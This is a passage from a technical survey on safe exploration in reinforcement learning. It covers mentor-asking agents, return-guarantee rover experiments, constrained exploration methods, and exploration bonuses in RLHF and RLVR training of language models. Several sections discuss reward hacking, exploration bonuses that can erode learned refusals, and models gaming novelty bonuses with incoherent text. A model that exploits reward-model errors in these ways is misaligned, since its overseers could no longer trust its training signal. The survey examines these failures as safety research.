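Mentee holds beliefs about the world and about the mentor's policy. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn a lot about either:

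chance of handing over = sum over m and k of [ 1/(m²(m + 1)) × min(1, η × G(m, k)/m) ]

Here G(m, k) is the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps under the mentor, where m is any positive whole number and k runs from 0 to m − 1. The constant η sets how readily Mentee hands over to the mentor. With η = 0.1, an expected gain of 1 bit from a single step adds 5 percentage points to the chance of handing over, and an expected gain of 10 bits or more adds 50. The formula includes recent expectations as well as current ones so that, once a lesson of m steps looks useful, that chance stays high long enough for the mentor to complete it.

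Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee's chance of handing control to the mentor goes to zero and that its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's. Mentee's initial uncertainty is finite, so it can gain only a finite amount of information. If it kept handing over control at some constant rate, it would have to gain an infinite amount. Once Mentee expects to learn nothing more from the mentor, it accurately predicts what the mentor's policy would earn, and it would switch to that policy if its own were worse. The proof requires that the mentor's true policy be among those Mentee considers and that Mentee's planning horizon be bounded.

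Unlike an imitator that asks for help, Mentee can outperform its mentor. It did so in an experiment on a 10-by-10 grid, where dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 three times in four. Each cell had a 0.2 probability of holding a trap, which gave a reward of −30 on every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor and more than the three asymptotically optimal designs, which explored until they fell into traps. It handed control to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps.

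This was an easy case for the method, because the mentor knew every trap. The guarantee also covers only Mentee's exploration. When Mentee acts on its own beliefs, a wrong generalisation can still lead it into a trap. Asking less and less often limits the demand on the mentor's time, but Mentee may then face a rare situation for the first time without the mentor's help.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that in general an algorithm must either constantly ask a mentor for help or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. However, if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn in a setting without catastrophes, an algorithm can also learn it in a dangerous one, while its rate of asking goes to zero. The 2025 paper, which adds Liévano-Karim as an author, extends this to an agent that also has to earn reward, with infinitely many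 states and no resets. The agent asks for help whenever its state isn't similar to ones it has already dealt with.

This is close to a test for untested states, but it requires a measure of similarity under which similar states require similar actions. Reducing the average loss can also take a very long time. Plaut and colleagues prove an upper bound on the total loss relative to the mentor that grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions that describe a state. Halving the bound on the average loss per step takes 64 times as many steps with two dimensions and about four million times as many with ten.

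An agent with nobody to ask may still be able to do nothing. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can abstain, for a reward of zero, or act, for a reward that is at most 1 but has no lower limit. If every situation is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to learn where acting would be worthwhile.

### Exploring only where return is likely

Moldovan and Abbeel keep the exploration bonus but limit where the agent may go to collect it. A policy is *δ-safe* if, when an operator recalls the agent at a random moment, the agent would return to its home state with a probability of at least δ. The agent chooses the δ-safe policy with the highest expected sum of rewards and bonuses. The rule works with any method that relies on an exploration bonus.

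Some simpler rules fail. For instance, requiring that a way back exists isn't enough, because the agent also has to know which way it is. If the return route is on the left in half of the worlds the agent considers possible and on the right in the other half, and a wrong turn is fatal, the agent has only an even chance of getting back, even though a route certainly exists.

Planning with an average of the possible worlds fails too. Suppose a door behind the agent either always opens or never does, with equal probability. In the averaged world, the door opens on half of all attempts, so an agent that keeps trying is sure to get through eventually. In reality, the agent has a 50% chance of being stuck forever.

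Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large problems. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to compute. They plan in the averaged world but subtract a penalty for uncertainty from the estimated chance of return. For a move that is possible with probability p, the penalty is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 for the door and zero for a move whose result the agent already knows. After each step the agent updates its beliefs and plans again, so once it has seen a way back, it may accept a move it previously rejected.

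They tested the method on a simulated rover, using height data from an area of Mars measuring 2 km by 1 km. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so a crater was a trap. It could measure heights from a distance, less accurately the farther away they were, and its bonus was an estimate of how much each move would reveal. The table shows how much its uncertainty about the terrain fell in 15,000 steps:

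| Required chance of return | Fall in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---:|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The unrestricted rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that applied the 98% rule to the averaged world, without the penalty, did just as badly. So in a world with traps, caution can make an agent a better explorer. Cautious rovers still faced a trade-off between safety and knowledge, since those that accepted a 30% risk of no return gathered almost five times as much information as those that accepted 2%. Requiring a 100% chance of return was impossible to satisfy.

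A guarantee of return also doesn't prevent damage along the way. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) adds a safety requirement for every state the rover enters, and tests the rover with one or both requirements. Without the guarantee of return, the rover quickly reached a place with no safe path onwards. With only the guarantee of return, it treated every state as reachable and explored unsafely. With both, it avoided a crater and explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach.

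Whether the rule prevents harm to other people and their property depends largely on what counts as the home state. A household robot that breaks a vase can still drive back to its charger. The rule would prohibit breaking the vase only if the home state were defined to include an intact vase.

### Exploration under safety constraints in 2025 and 2026

Standard methods for training agents under a safety limit aim to satisfy it by the end of training. *CRAX* (2026) measured how far several of these methods exceeded a limit on harm before training ended. In a task where a simulated humanoid runs, all but one exceeded the limit during training, although all of them satisfied it at the end. One method's average overshoot in that task was larger than the limit itself. Results can be far worse with no limit. In a swing-up task in *Back to Base* (2025), an ordinary learning agent behaved unsafely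 in over 99% of its training episodes. A filter that overrode dangerous actions made learning much safer, and an extended version also returned the system to a region from which it could start the next episode.

Other methods aim to respect the limit from the first step. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, still use the rover as their example, with data from the same part of Mars. Their agent assumes that safety can't change faster than a known rate L per unit of distance. It adds a state to its safe set only if

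lowest plausible safety of a known state − L × distance ≥ threshold

and only if it can also reach the new state and return from it. It then takes measurements at the edge of the safe set, where its uncertainty is greatest. In their test, slopes above 29 degrees were unsafe and L was 0.08 per cell. At that rate, a cell known to be flat vouches for the slope of any cell up to six away in a straight line. A cliff that rises faster than L allows would break the guarantee.

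*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to robots whose movements are partly random, such as a rover skidding on sand. A state counts as safe only if the robot can get there and back without leaving the safe area, whatever the random outcomes. The robot must know the probabilities of those outcomes. When it has to push several objects around, such as bottles on a table, the method no longer guarantees that it can return, because a moving object can block the way back. If the robot gets stuck, the method allows it to lower its safety margin step by step, down to a set minimum.

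*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) combines an exploration bonus with a cautious policy that can take over at any time. Before each action, the agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if it takes that action and the cautious policy then takes over. If the total reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes over immediately. With a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 6, the agent may take an action whose estimated remaining cost is 3, but not one whose estimate is 4.5. In five runs with a real remote-controlled race car that had to get past three obstacles, the car ended up with about twice the cautious policy's reward and stayed within its budget throughout learning.

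Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the exploration bonus with a minimum amount of uncertainty that each policy the agent tries must encounter. The agent otherwise maximises task reward, so it deliberately explores only when it would learn too little from the most rewarding policy. The policy must also satisfy the safety limit in every sampled model of the world. When the researchers checked the limit only in the average model, the agent violated it in both simulated tasks, the same failure as with the averaged door.

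| Method | Violations while learning | What it must know in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Murali and colleagues | 0 on Martian terrain, against 1 for an earlier method | Where each action leads, a safe starting area, and how fast safety can change with distance |
| Wendl and colleagues | None in any task, judged by average cost | A safe policy to fall back on, how sharply the world can change, and how uncertain its own model is |
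| Vignola and colleagues | None in any episode of two simulated tasks | A rough model with a known maximum error, and a policy that is safe under every version of it |

The last two methods also need someone to reset the system between episodes. They limit expected cost, so a single episode can still exceed the limit. Wendl and colleagues judged safety in simulation by the average over 128 attempts.

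These results show that an agent can explore without breaking a limit, provided its designers can state the limit and supply the knowledge in the right-hand column. Vignola and colleagues say that the problem is ill-posed without prior knowledge, because nobody could certify any policy as safe. Designers often lack that knowledge about untested states.

The race car's fallback policy, for example, is a safeguard learned from a simulator or recorded data, and it has to take over after the exploring policy has led the car somewhere new. Wendl and colleagues raise the estimated cost wherever the car's model is uncertain, so that the fallback policy takes over sooner in unfamiliar places. Their implementation measures uncertainty by how much several neural networks disagree. If the networks agree on a wrong prediction in a state that none of them has data about, the fallback policy will take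 over too late.

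## Exploration bonuses in training on human preferences, and how the reference penalty cancels them

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model learns largely from people's ratings of answers it wrote itself. Raters can judge only sampled answers, so they may never see an excellent or harmful answer that the model almost never gives. Since 2024, several groups have added exploration bonuses to RLHF. The usual training objective also includes a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and this penalty cancels the most common theoretical form of the bonus.

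### From comparisons to a new policy

Online training on preferences repeats four steps:

1. The current model writes two answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. A person, or another AI model standing in for one, picks the better answer.
3. The developers fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score, to all the comparisons so far.
4. The language model trains to raise its average score minus β times its KL divergence from the reference policy.

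Step 3 usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that answer A beats answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

A difference of 1 gives a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

Step 4 has the exact solution mentioned earlier, which Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, use as their starting point:

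new probability of y = reference probability of y × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference gives one answer nearly every time and another answer one time in a million. For the rare answer to become as likely as the common one, exp(reward advantage/β) must equal a million, so the advantage must be β × ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8β. With β = 1, raters would have to prefer the rare answer all but one time in a million. With β = 0.1, the advantage only has to be 1.38, which means raters would have to prefer the rare answer four times out of five.

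The formula multiplies existing probabilities, so an answer with a reference probability of zero stays at zero. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) describes this as reweighting what the base model already supports. Language models give almost every string some tiny probability, so in practice the limit makes unlikely answers harder to reach rather than impossible.

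### What chance sampling misses

With β = 0.1, the ideal policy gives that one-in-a-million answer half the time. But a model that starts as a copy of the reference needs about a million samples to produce it once, and until then no rater can judge it better. With β = 0.05, the same reward advantage would lead the ideal policy to give a one-in-a-trillion answer half the time. As the penalty weakens, rarer answers become worth finding, and the number of samples needed to find them by chance grows exponentially in 1/β.

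Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove a version of this for direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO skips the separate reward model by reading the closed form backwards: a policy π implies a reward of β log(π/π_ref), plus a constant for each prompt, so developers can train the language model directly on the comparisons. Xie and colleagues construct a problem with only two possible answers in which online DPO can stay at least 1/8 short of the best achievable value for

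½ × exp(1/(8β)) rounds

That is about six rounds at β = 0.05, but 134,000 at β = 0.01 and 36 billion at β = 0.005. This is a worst case because the reference policy is chosen to hide the better answer.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) later proved that a learner with no bonus, which acts only on its current estimates, accumulates losses that grow only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalty keeps the best policy's probability for every answer within a factor of exp(1/β) of the reference's, so samples from the reference eventually cover everything the best policy would do. The bound on losses is multiplied by the same factor, which is 2.7 at β = 1, about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about 3 × 10⁴³ at β = 0.01. This result is therefore compatible with the earlier one, since chance sampling is enough under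 a strong penalty but potentially hopeless under a weak one. Kang proves even faster learning of which answer is best, assuming that it beats every alternative by a fixed margin, but that proof also uses a factor exponential in 1/β.

Bonuses are therefore most useful when the penalty is weakest. Xie and colleagues focus on small β because it lets the model produce new kinds of answers, and they note that the choice of β matters for safety.

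### Optimism about the reward model

Three methods appeared at about the same time in May 2024: XPO from Xie and colleagues, VPO from Mei and colleagues, and SELM from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models*. All three use the optimism behind count bonuses, but they apply it when fitting the reward model and don't count anything. Many reward models fit the same comparisons about equally well, since they differ mainly on answers that nobody has compared. The bonus favours the reward model that promises the most:

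minimise: misfit to the comparisons − κ × J*(r)

Here J*(r) is the highest value any policy could reach in step 4 if the rewards were r, and κ sets the strength of the bonus.

Zhang and colleagues explain that a reward model chosen in this way can give very high scores to answers on which it has little data. The policy then produces those answers, and their ratings correct the reward model if the scores were too high. Mei and colleagues value the method because it doesn't require explicit estimates of uncertainty, which are very hard to make for large neural networks.

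### Why the bonus cancels

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that adding J* in this form doesn't change the resulting policy at all. Putting the closed form into the objective of step 4 gives, for each prompt,

J*(r) = β log Z, where Z = average over reference answers of exp(r(y)/β)

The closed form also says that r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant. Leaving the constant aside for a moment, exp(r(y)/β) is simply π(y)/π_ref(y), and so

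Z = sum over y of π_ref(y) × π(y)/π_ref(y) = sum over y of π(y) = 1

The ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's, averaged over the reference's answers, is 1 for any policy. For example, if the reference splits its answers 90/10 and the policy splits them 50/50, the average is 0.9 × (0.5/0.9) + 0.1 × (0.5/0.1) = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so a policy that explores gets the same bonus as one that stays identical to the reference.

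Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt raises J* by 5 but doesn't change the policy or any predicted comparison. The fitting step can therefore increase the bonus without limit while never favouring an unfamiliar answer over a familiar one.

Li and colleagues then replace the usual penalty with related ones. Forward KL swaps the two policies in the KL formula, and the Hellinger distance is another measure of how far two distributions differ. With these penalties the bonus no longer vanishes, but it discourages exploration. In the 90/10 example, leaving out constants, the forward-KL bonus is 0 if the policy stays at 90/10 and −0.37 if it moves to 50/50. The Hellinger bonus falls from 1 to 0.89 for the same move. They prove that, for a broad class of penalties, the bonus is highest when the policy equals the reference.

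### What the three methods do in practice

The proof applies to the formula with J*, but not to SELM, XPO or VPO as their developers implemented them. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and attribute the methods' success to adaptations and approximations made when turning the theory into code.

Mei and colleagues had in fact identified the problem of the constant themselves. VPO requires the average reward over a fixed set of typical answers, the calibration distribution, to be zero, which rules out adding 5 to everything. The bonus then becomes

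−β × average over calibration answers of log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

and this does depend on the policy. SELM instead subtracts the reward of an answer sampled from the reference, so any constant cancels. XPO arrives at nearly the same term by another route, and its authors describe the result as a one-line change to DPO. In SELM and XPO the added term lowers the probability of answers that the reference gives. Because probabilities add up to one, other answers become likelier, and the comparisons influence which ones. In the 90/10 example, the term is 0.37 higher for the 50/50 policy than for one that stays put, which is exactly the forward-KL bonus with its sign reversed.

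Li and colleagues still object that VPO's code uses rejected answers for calibration, whose average reward need not be zero. This objection has limited force because only differences in reward matter, so a developer can recentre any reward on any fixed set of answers. However, the proof for VPO assumes a fixed set, and rejected answers accumulate during training. Li and colleagues also object that the derivations of SELM and XPO work only with the usual KL penalty, but this matters little to a developer who already uses that penalty.

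XPO and VPO differ more in their guarantees than in their code. Xie and colleagues prove that XPO avoids the factor exponential in 1/β, which remains in the bound for VPO. XPO's bound is still exponential in the range of the rewards, and Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace this to which answers are compared. If two good answers are 5 and 6 points better than a weak one, they beat it 99.3% and 99.8% of the time, so it takes a great many ratings to tell them apart. When the two are compared directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, so far fewer ratings are needed. Chen and colleagues therefore base the bonus on predicted wins instead of predicted reward, and periodically update the model that supplies the opposing answers to a recent version of the model being trained. Their bound grows only polynomially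 with the reward range.

Gains over DPO without a bonus were modest. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of instruction following, the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr reached a win rate of 24.3% after three rounds of SELM and 22.2% after three rounds of DPO. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 34.7% and 33.2%. With Zephyr, VPO led DPO by two points after one round and matched it after three. Zhang and colleagues found that SELM became less effective when the bonus was too large.

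### A corrected bonus

Li and colleagues define optimism by a condition on the bonus: it must push an answer's probability up more strongly, the more rarely earlier policies gave that answer. To meet this condition, they calculate J* from a modified reward that also depends on the reference probability, chosen to offset the pull of the penalty. Under the usual KL penalty, the result, called the General Exploratory Bonus, simplifies to

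average over reference answers of u(y)

where u can be any function above 1 that falls as the trained policy's probability of y rises. Two of their choices are 2 − π(y) and 1/π(y). With the first, the bonus in the 90/10 example rises from 1.18 to 1.5 when the policy moves to 50/50. The terms in SELM, XPO and VPO are special cases, so the new framework mostly explains and extends the earlier methods.

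The experiments used three rounds of training, with a reward model in place of human raters. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each trained model won against its own starting point, under the usual KL penalty:

| Method | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| DPO, no bonus | 78.4 | 73.1 |
| SELM | 77.6 | 74.2 |
| XPO | 79.7 | 72.4 |
| VPO | 78.6 | 71.6 |
| General Exploratory Bonus (three versions) | 79.7–81.0 | 74.3–75.0 |

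The uncorrected bonus scored the same as no bonus here, as the proof implies. With the Hellinger penalty, it did worse than no bonus on both models (71.5 against 72.7, and 68.2 against 71.1). With forward KL, it did worse on Mistral but slightly better on Llama 3. Li and colleagues ran the corrected versions and DPO five times each under all three penalties, and 13 of the 18 improvements in win rate were statistically significant at the 5% level.

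The gains were larger when good answers were rare. The researchers took a set of mathematics problems, removed those that the reference model solved within two attempts, and trained on the remaining 12,000. On the AIME 2025 competition, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 23.2% with DPO to between 28.2% and 29.5% with the corrected bonuses. In a simulated choice among 1,000 actions, where the reference model almost never took the best one, DPO settled on a worse action, while training with any of the three corrected bonuses found the best.

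On ordinary prompts, the bonus changed the model's answers only modestly. The model sampled more answers that were improbable under the reference model, but the share of distinct word pairs in its text stayed at about 27% with or without the bonus. An AI judge rated the answers about as coherent as before. Li and colleagues conclude that the bonus leads to moderately uncommon answers that still make sense.

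The cancellation also affects only one way of building a bonus. In *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) add a separate bonus to each answer's reward, based on how much the reward models that fit the data disagree about that answer. This bonus differs between answers, so it doesn't cancel, and they prove logarithmic losses for it under a wide range of penalties. A small β amplifies the bonus. With β = 0.1, the maximum bonus of 1 multiplies an answer's odds by about 22,000, which would raise its probability from one in a million to about 2%. But calculating the disagreement for a large model takes a lot of computation.

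### Where the reward model has least data

In the Atari experiments, a state that was new to the agent could be familiar to its developers. In preference training, what is new to the model and what is new to its developers overlap more. Li and colleagues use the reference model as a stand-in for all earlier policies, so their bonus favours answers that the reference model rarely gives. The first comparisons usually come from the reference model too, so the reward model also has the least data on these answers.

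*From Approximation to Emergence* explains that the penalty keeps the policy near the region where the reward model was trained. Without it, the policy can collapse onto a few answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) links smaller KL penalties to more reward hacking. The penalty's protection depends on how well the reference itself behaves, and it weakens if developers replace the reference with the newest model after every round, as SELM does. If the reward stayed the same, three such rounds would multiply each probability by exp(r/β) three times, which is equivalent to one round with β divided by three. The one-in-a-million answer would then need an advantage of 0.46 instead of 1.38.

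A bonus that the penalty doesn't cancel could also weaken a learned safeguard directly. If the reference model usually refuses a harmful request, a bonus that lowers the probability of common answers tends to make refusal less likely. The comparisons can outweigh this effect if raters have judged refusals on similar prompts. Li and colleagues apply their bonus only to the answer that lost each comparison, which spares any refusal that raters preferred. They did so to keep training from making preferred answers less likely, and the restriction also raised one version's win rate on Mistral from 79.8% to 81.0%. The benchmarks in these experiments measure helpfulness, knowledge and reasoning, so they don't show how much the bonus affects refusals.

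The opposite approach is pessimism, which lowers the reward wherever the reward model is uncertain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive both approaches from one formula:

optimistic reward = β log(average of exp(r/β))

pessimistic reward = −β log(average of exp(−r/β))

The average is over the rewards the answer might deserve. Suppose β = 0.1 and an unfamiliar answer is equally likely to deserve 0 or 1. Its optimistic reward is 0.93 and its pessimistic reward is 0.07. A familiar answer that certainly deserves 0.5 gets 0.5 either way, so the choice of sign determines which answer the model learns to give.

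Mei and colleagues choose the sign of VPO's bonus according to whether new ratings will follow. When the set of comparisons is fixed, they reverse the bonus, which makes VPO pessimistic. On a set of science questions, DPO's accuracy dropped significantly after 1,000 training steps, while the pessimistic VPO's accuracy held steady. As in offline reinforcement learning, pessimism helps because there is no new feedback to correct an overestimate.

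### When raters judge the rare answers

Exploration can make a model safer if people rate the new answers, because rare kinds of answers are no longer untested once enough examples have been judged. If a model gives a particular kind of dangerous answer one time in a million, 100,000 rated answers have only about a 10% chance of including one. If exploration raises the rate to one in a thousand, raters will see about a hundred, and training can teach the model to avoid them. Optimism also favors answers that the reward model might overrate, which later training would otherwise exploit. In the usual set-up, nobody acts on the sampled text, so discovering a harmful answer takes one rating and causes no accident.

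How far this extends a safeguard depends on the ratings. In the language-model experiments with SELM, VPO and the General Exploratory Bonus, AI models supplied the ratings, and SELM's rater had only 0.4 billion parameters. A small rater may be just as unreliable on unusual answers as the reward model it is meant to correct. Comparisons also give only relative judgements. If both answers are harmful, one still wins. The Bradley–Terry model can't represent that both are unacceptable, because it uses only the difference between their rewards, which stays the same when a constant is added to every reward. A safety programme would need some absolute judgements, or a safe alternative in every comparison.

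Raters judge the answers that each update makes more likely before the next update, so those that the final update makes more likely are still unrated when training ends. Zhang and colleagues expect the comparisons to outweigh the bonus as data accumulates, which would narrow this gap. Developers could also leave the bonus out of the last round so that it doesn't push the released model toward unrated answers.

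All these methods explore answers to prompts the developers supplied, so a safeguard can still fail on a kind of request missing from those prompts, even after thorough exploration. Automated testing can search for such requests, and rewarding novelty helps it find more varied failures.

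## Curiosity bonuses in training language models to reason

A program can grade answers to many mathematics and programming problems without human raters, by checking the final answer or running the code. Researchers call training on these grades reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR has made language models much better at reasoning, but it also tends to make a model's answers to a problem more alike. Since 2025, several groups have tried to restore the variety with exploration bonuses.

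### Scores from a program, and the loss of variety

In a common algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each problem. A program scores each answer, for example +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. Training then raises or lowers the probability of each answer according to its advantage:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / spread of scores in the group

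If one of eight answers is right, its advantage is about 2.6 and each wrong answer's is about −0.38. If all eight get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

*Entropy* measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. During RLVR, entropy often drops steeply, which researchers call entropy collapse, and accuracy stops improving at about the same time. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, proves for a simplified model that the slope training follows is at most twice the entropy. Learning therefore stalls as entropy approaches zero, even if much better answers exist.

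The obvious remedy is to reward entropy directly, which works well in robotics and games, but Shen found that it adds little or nothing in language models. Shen also cites another group that got the same accuracy whatever weight it gave the bonus. The main difficulty is the size of the vocabulary. An entropy bonus pushes all tokens towards equal probability, and nearly all of them are wrong. If it moves just 0.1% of the probability at each step to tokens that ruin the answer, an answer of 1,000 tokens has only a 37% chance of avoiding them all. In an artificial task with 100,000 actions, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal, but not when only 1 or 5 were. Shen got better results by calculating entropy over only the most likely tokens and adjusting the weight of the bonus during training.

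### Why hashed counts failed

In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried to count lines of reasoning, using the same square-root bonus as in Atari games. Since almost no two long answers are identical, they needed a way to group similar ones. They summarised each answer as a list of numbers taken from the model's internal activity, multiplied the list by a random matrix, and kept only the signs of the results. Answers with the same pattern of signs went into the same cell, and the program counted the answers in each cell.

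Most answers fell into the same cell or neighbouring ones. If a cell already holds 1,000 answers, the next answer there gets a bonus of 1/√1,001, or about 0.03, whether it uses a completely new method of proof or repeats the usual one. Dai and colleagues concluded that a single list of numbers can't adequately represent a long chain of reasoning. Other researchers still use such lists. *ExTra* (2026) rewards the distance between the lists for different answers, which avoids the coarse cells but still depends on the lists capturing differences in reasoning.

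### Surprise and disagreement

Curiosity-Driven Exploration (CDE), the method that Dai and colleagues proposed instead, uses two signals that the training process already produces or can easily be made to produce. The first is how improbable the model's answer was under its own policy:

surprise = −(average log probability of the answer's tokens)

An answer whose tokens each had a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of 0.11, and one whose tokens each had a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69. An entropy bonus depends only on the probabilities before the model picks a token, so it is the same whichever token follows. The surprise bonus depends on the answer the model gave. Among right answers, it is larger for unusual ones, and among wrong answers, it is smallest for those the model gave confidently.

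However, this bonus has a weakness similar to the noisy-TV problem. The model's average surprise at its answers is a measure of how random those answers are, so the model can keep earning the bonus by staying random. Unlike a bonus based on visit counts, this one doesn't fade with experience.

The second signal needs a *critic*, a network that predicts the final score from the text so far. GRPO has no critic, but the older Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) algorithm does. Dai and colleagues gave the critic several outputs, or heads, and used the standard deviation of their predictions as the bonus. This resembles the disagreement between world models in earlier curious agents, but the heads predict a score instead of the next observation.

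Dai and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, this disagreement approaches a count bonus as data accumulates. The proof assumes that each head trains on a random share ζ of the data. The bonus contains the factor √((1 − ζ)/ζ), which is 1 if each head trains on half the data and 0 if each trains on all of it. In the main runs with two and four heads, every head trained on all the data, so the theorem can't explain any benefit in those runs.

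Measurements more directly support the link between disagreement and novelty. Average disagreement fell steadily during training. It was larger on unseen mathematics problems and on science questions than on the training problems, which suggests that it could help flag unfamiliar inputs.

### A cap on the bonus

A model can inflate some cheap measures of novelty by writing incoherent text, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* points out. Dai and colleagues therefore limit the surprise bonus to a fraction of the score for correctness:

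total = score + w × min(|score|/κ, α × surprise)

Here w is the weight of the bonus, α scales the surprise, and κ is the clipping ratio, which was 3 in the experiments. With w = 1, the bonus can raise a wrong answer's score from −1 to at most −2/3 and a right answer's from +1 to at most 4/3, so a wrong answer always scores below a right one, however surprising it is. With α = 1, as in the experiments, the bonus stops growing once an answer's surprise reaches 1/3, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 72%.

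The cap gives less protection when every answer in a GRPO group is wrong. Suppose seven wrong answers each have a surprise of 0.1, for a total of −0.9, and the eighth reaches the cap, for a total of −2/3. GRPO divides by the group's spread, so the small difference between these totals still produces a large advantage. The eighth answer gets about 2.6, the same as a single right answer among seven wrong ones would get without a bonus. On problems the model can't yet solve, the formula can strongly reinforce an answer just for being unusual.

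A developer can avoid this by discarding groups where every answer is wrong, or by giving the bonus only to right answers. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* uses the second method, because training became unstable when every answer could earn the bonus.

### About three points on a competition test

Dai and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3-4B-Base, for 300 steps on a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. They tested it on four benchmarks, including the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school competition. The table gives the percentage of right answers, with the AIME figures averaged over 16 attempts per problem:

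| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of four tests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GRPO | 20.8 | 21.0 | 48.2 |
| GRPO with surprise bonus | 23.3 | 23.5 | 50.6 |
| PPO | 17.8 | 17.5 | 46.5 |
| PPO with 2 heads | 19.6 | 19.6 | 46.6 |
| PPO with 4 heads | 21.5 | 21.5 | 48.5 |
| PPO with 16 heads | 20.5 | 20.0 | 48.6 |

The reported gain on AIME is about 3 points. Each edition has 30 problems, so this is roughly one more problem solved per attempt. The surprise bonus also raised the share of 2024 problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts, from 41.9% to 48.5%. Models with either bonus improved more slowly than the others at first but overtook them later.

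The surprise bonus helped only when its weight was reduced during training. With a constant weight, the average over the four tests was 48.2, the same as without a bonus. Reducing the weight gradually gave 48.7 or 49.7, depending on the schedule, and keeping it high before dropping it abruptly gave 50.6. The disagreement bonus had a constant weight, but the disagreement shrank during training. Neither using more than four heads nor changing the share of data that each head saw made much difference.

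The surprise bonus also affected how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy. Under plain GRPO, the model initially assigned higher probabilities to right answers than to wrong ones, but this gap disappeared during training, whereas it remained with the bonus. That could be useful for safety, because a system can use low confidence as a reason to ask for help only if its confidence is still related to correctness.

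### Training without the KL penalty

Dai and colleagues include a KL penalty in their formulas for both algorithms, but they set its coefficient to zero in their runs. For a single answer, the penalty splits into two parts:

−β log(π/π_ref) = β × (−log π) − β × (−log π_ref)

The first part rewards answers that are improbable under the current policy, much like the surprise bonus. The second penalizes answers that are improbable under the reference policy. As tested, CDE includes a reward like the first part but no penalty like the second. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) goes further by rewarding answers that are improbable under a frozen reference model, but only if they are correct.

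Both GRPO and PPO still discourage large changes in a single step. In these runs, changing a token's probability by more than 20% relative to the previous version of the model brought no further gain in the training objective. But small changes compound, so ten increases of 20% multiply a probability by about six.

*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* describes the standard form of DAPO, a variant of GRPO that many of these studies use or compare themselves with, as having no KL penalty. Other groups keep the penalty, and it is unclear how many training runs omit it.

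### When a bonus adds little or does harm

In the same paper, adding a random network distillation bonus directly to DAPO's reward made the model's answers more varied, but its average accuracy in mathematics was lower than with plain DAPO. This fits the result that a surprise bonus with a constant weight gave no gain.

The paper's alternative keeps exploration in a separate model. An explorer trains with the bonus, and a filter keeps its shortest correct solution to each problem. Another model, the student, learns from up to 500 of these solutions per round and then trains on correctness alone. The student did better than a model trained with plain DAPO for four times as many steps. It never received a reward for novelty, but benefited from exploration through the solutions the explorer found.

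In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model needs a bonus to solve new problems. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a small collection of paragraphs. On the harder questions, the second search depended on what the first one found. They gave a bonus of 0.1 to any attempt that retrieved a set of paragraphs no other attempt in the batch had retrieved. All runs included a KL penalty.

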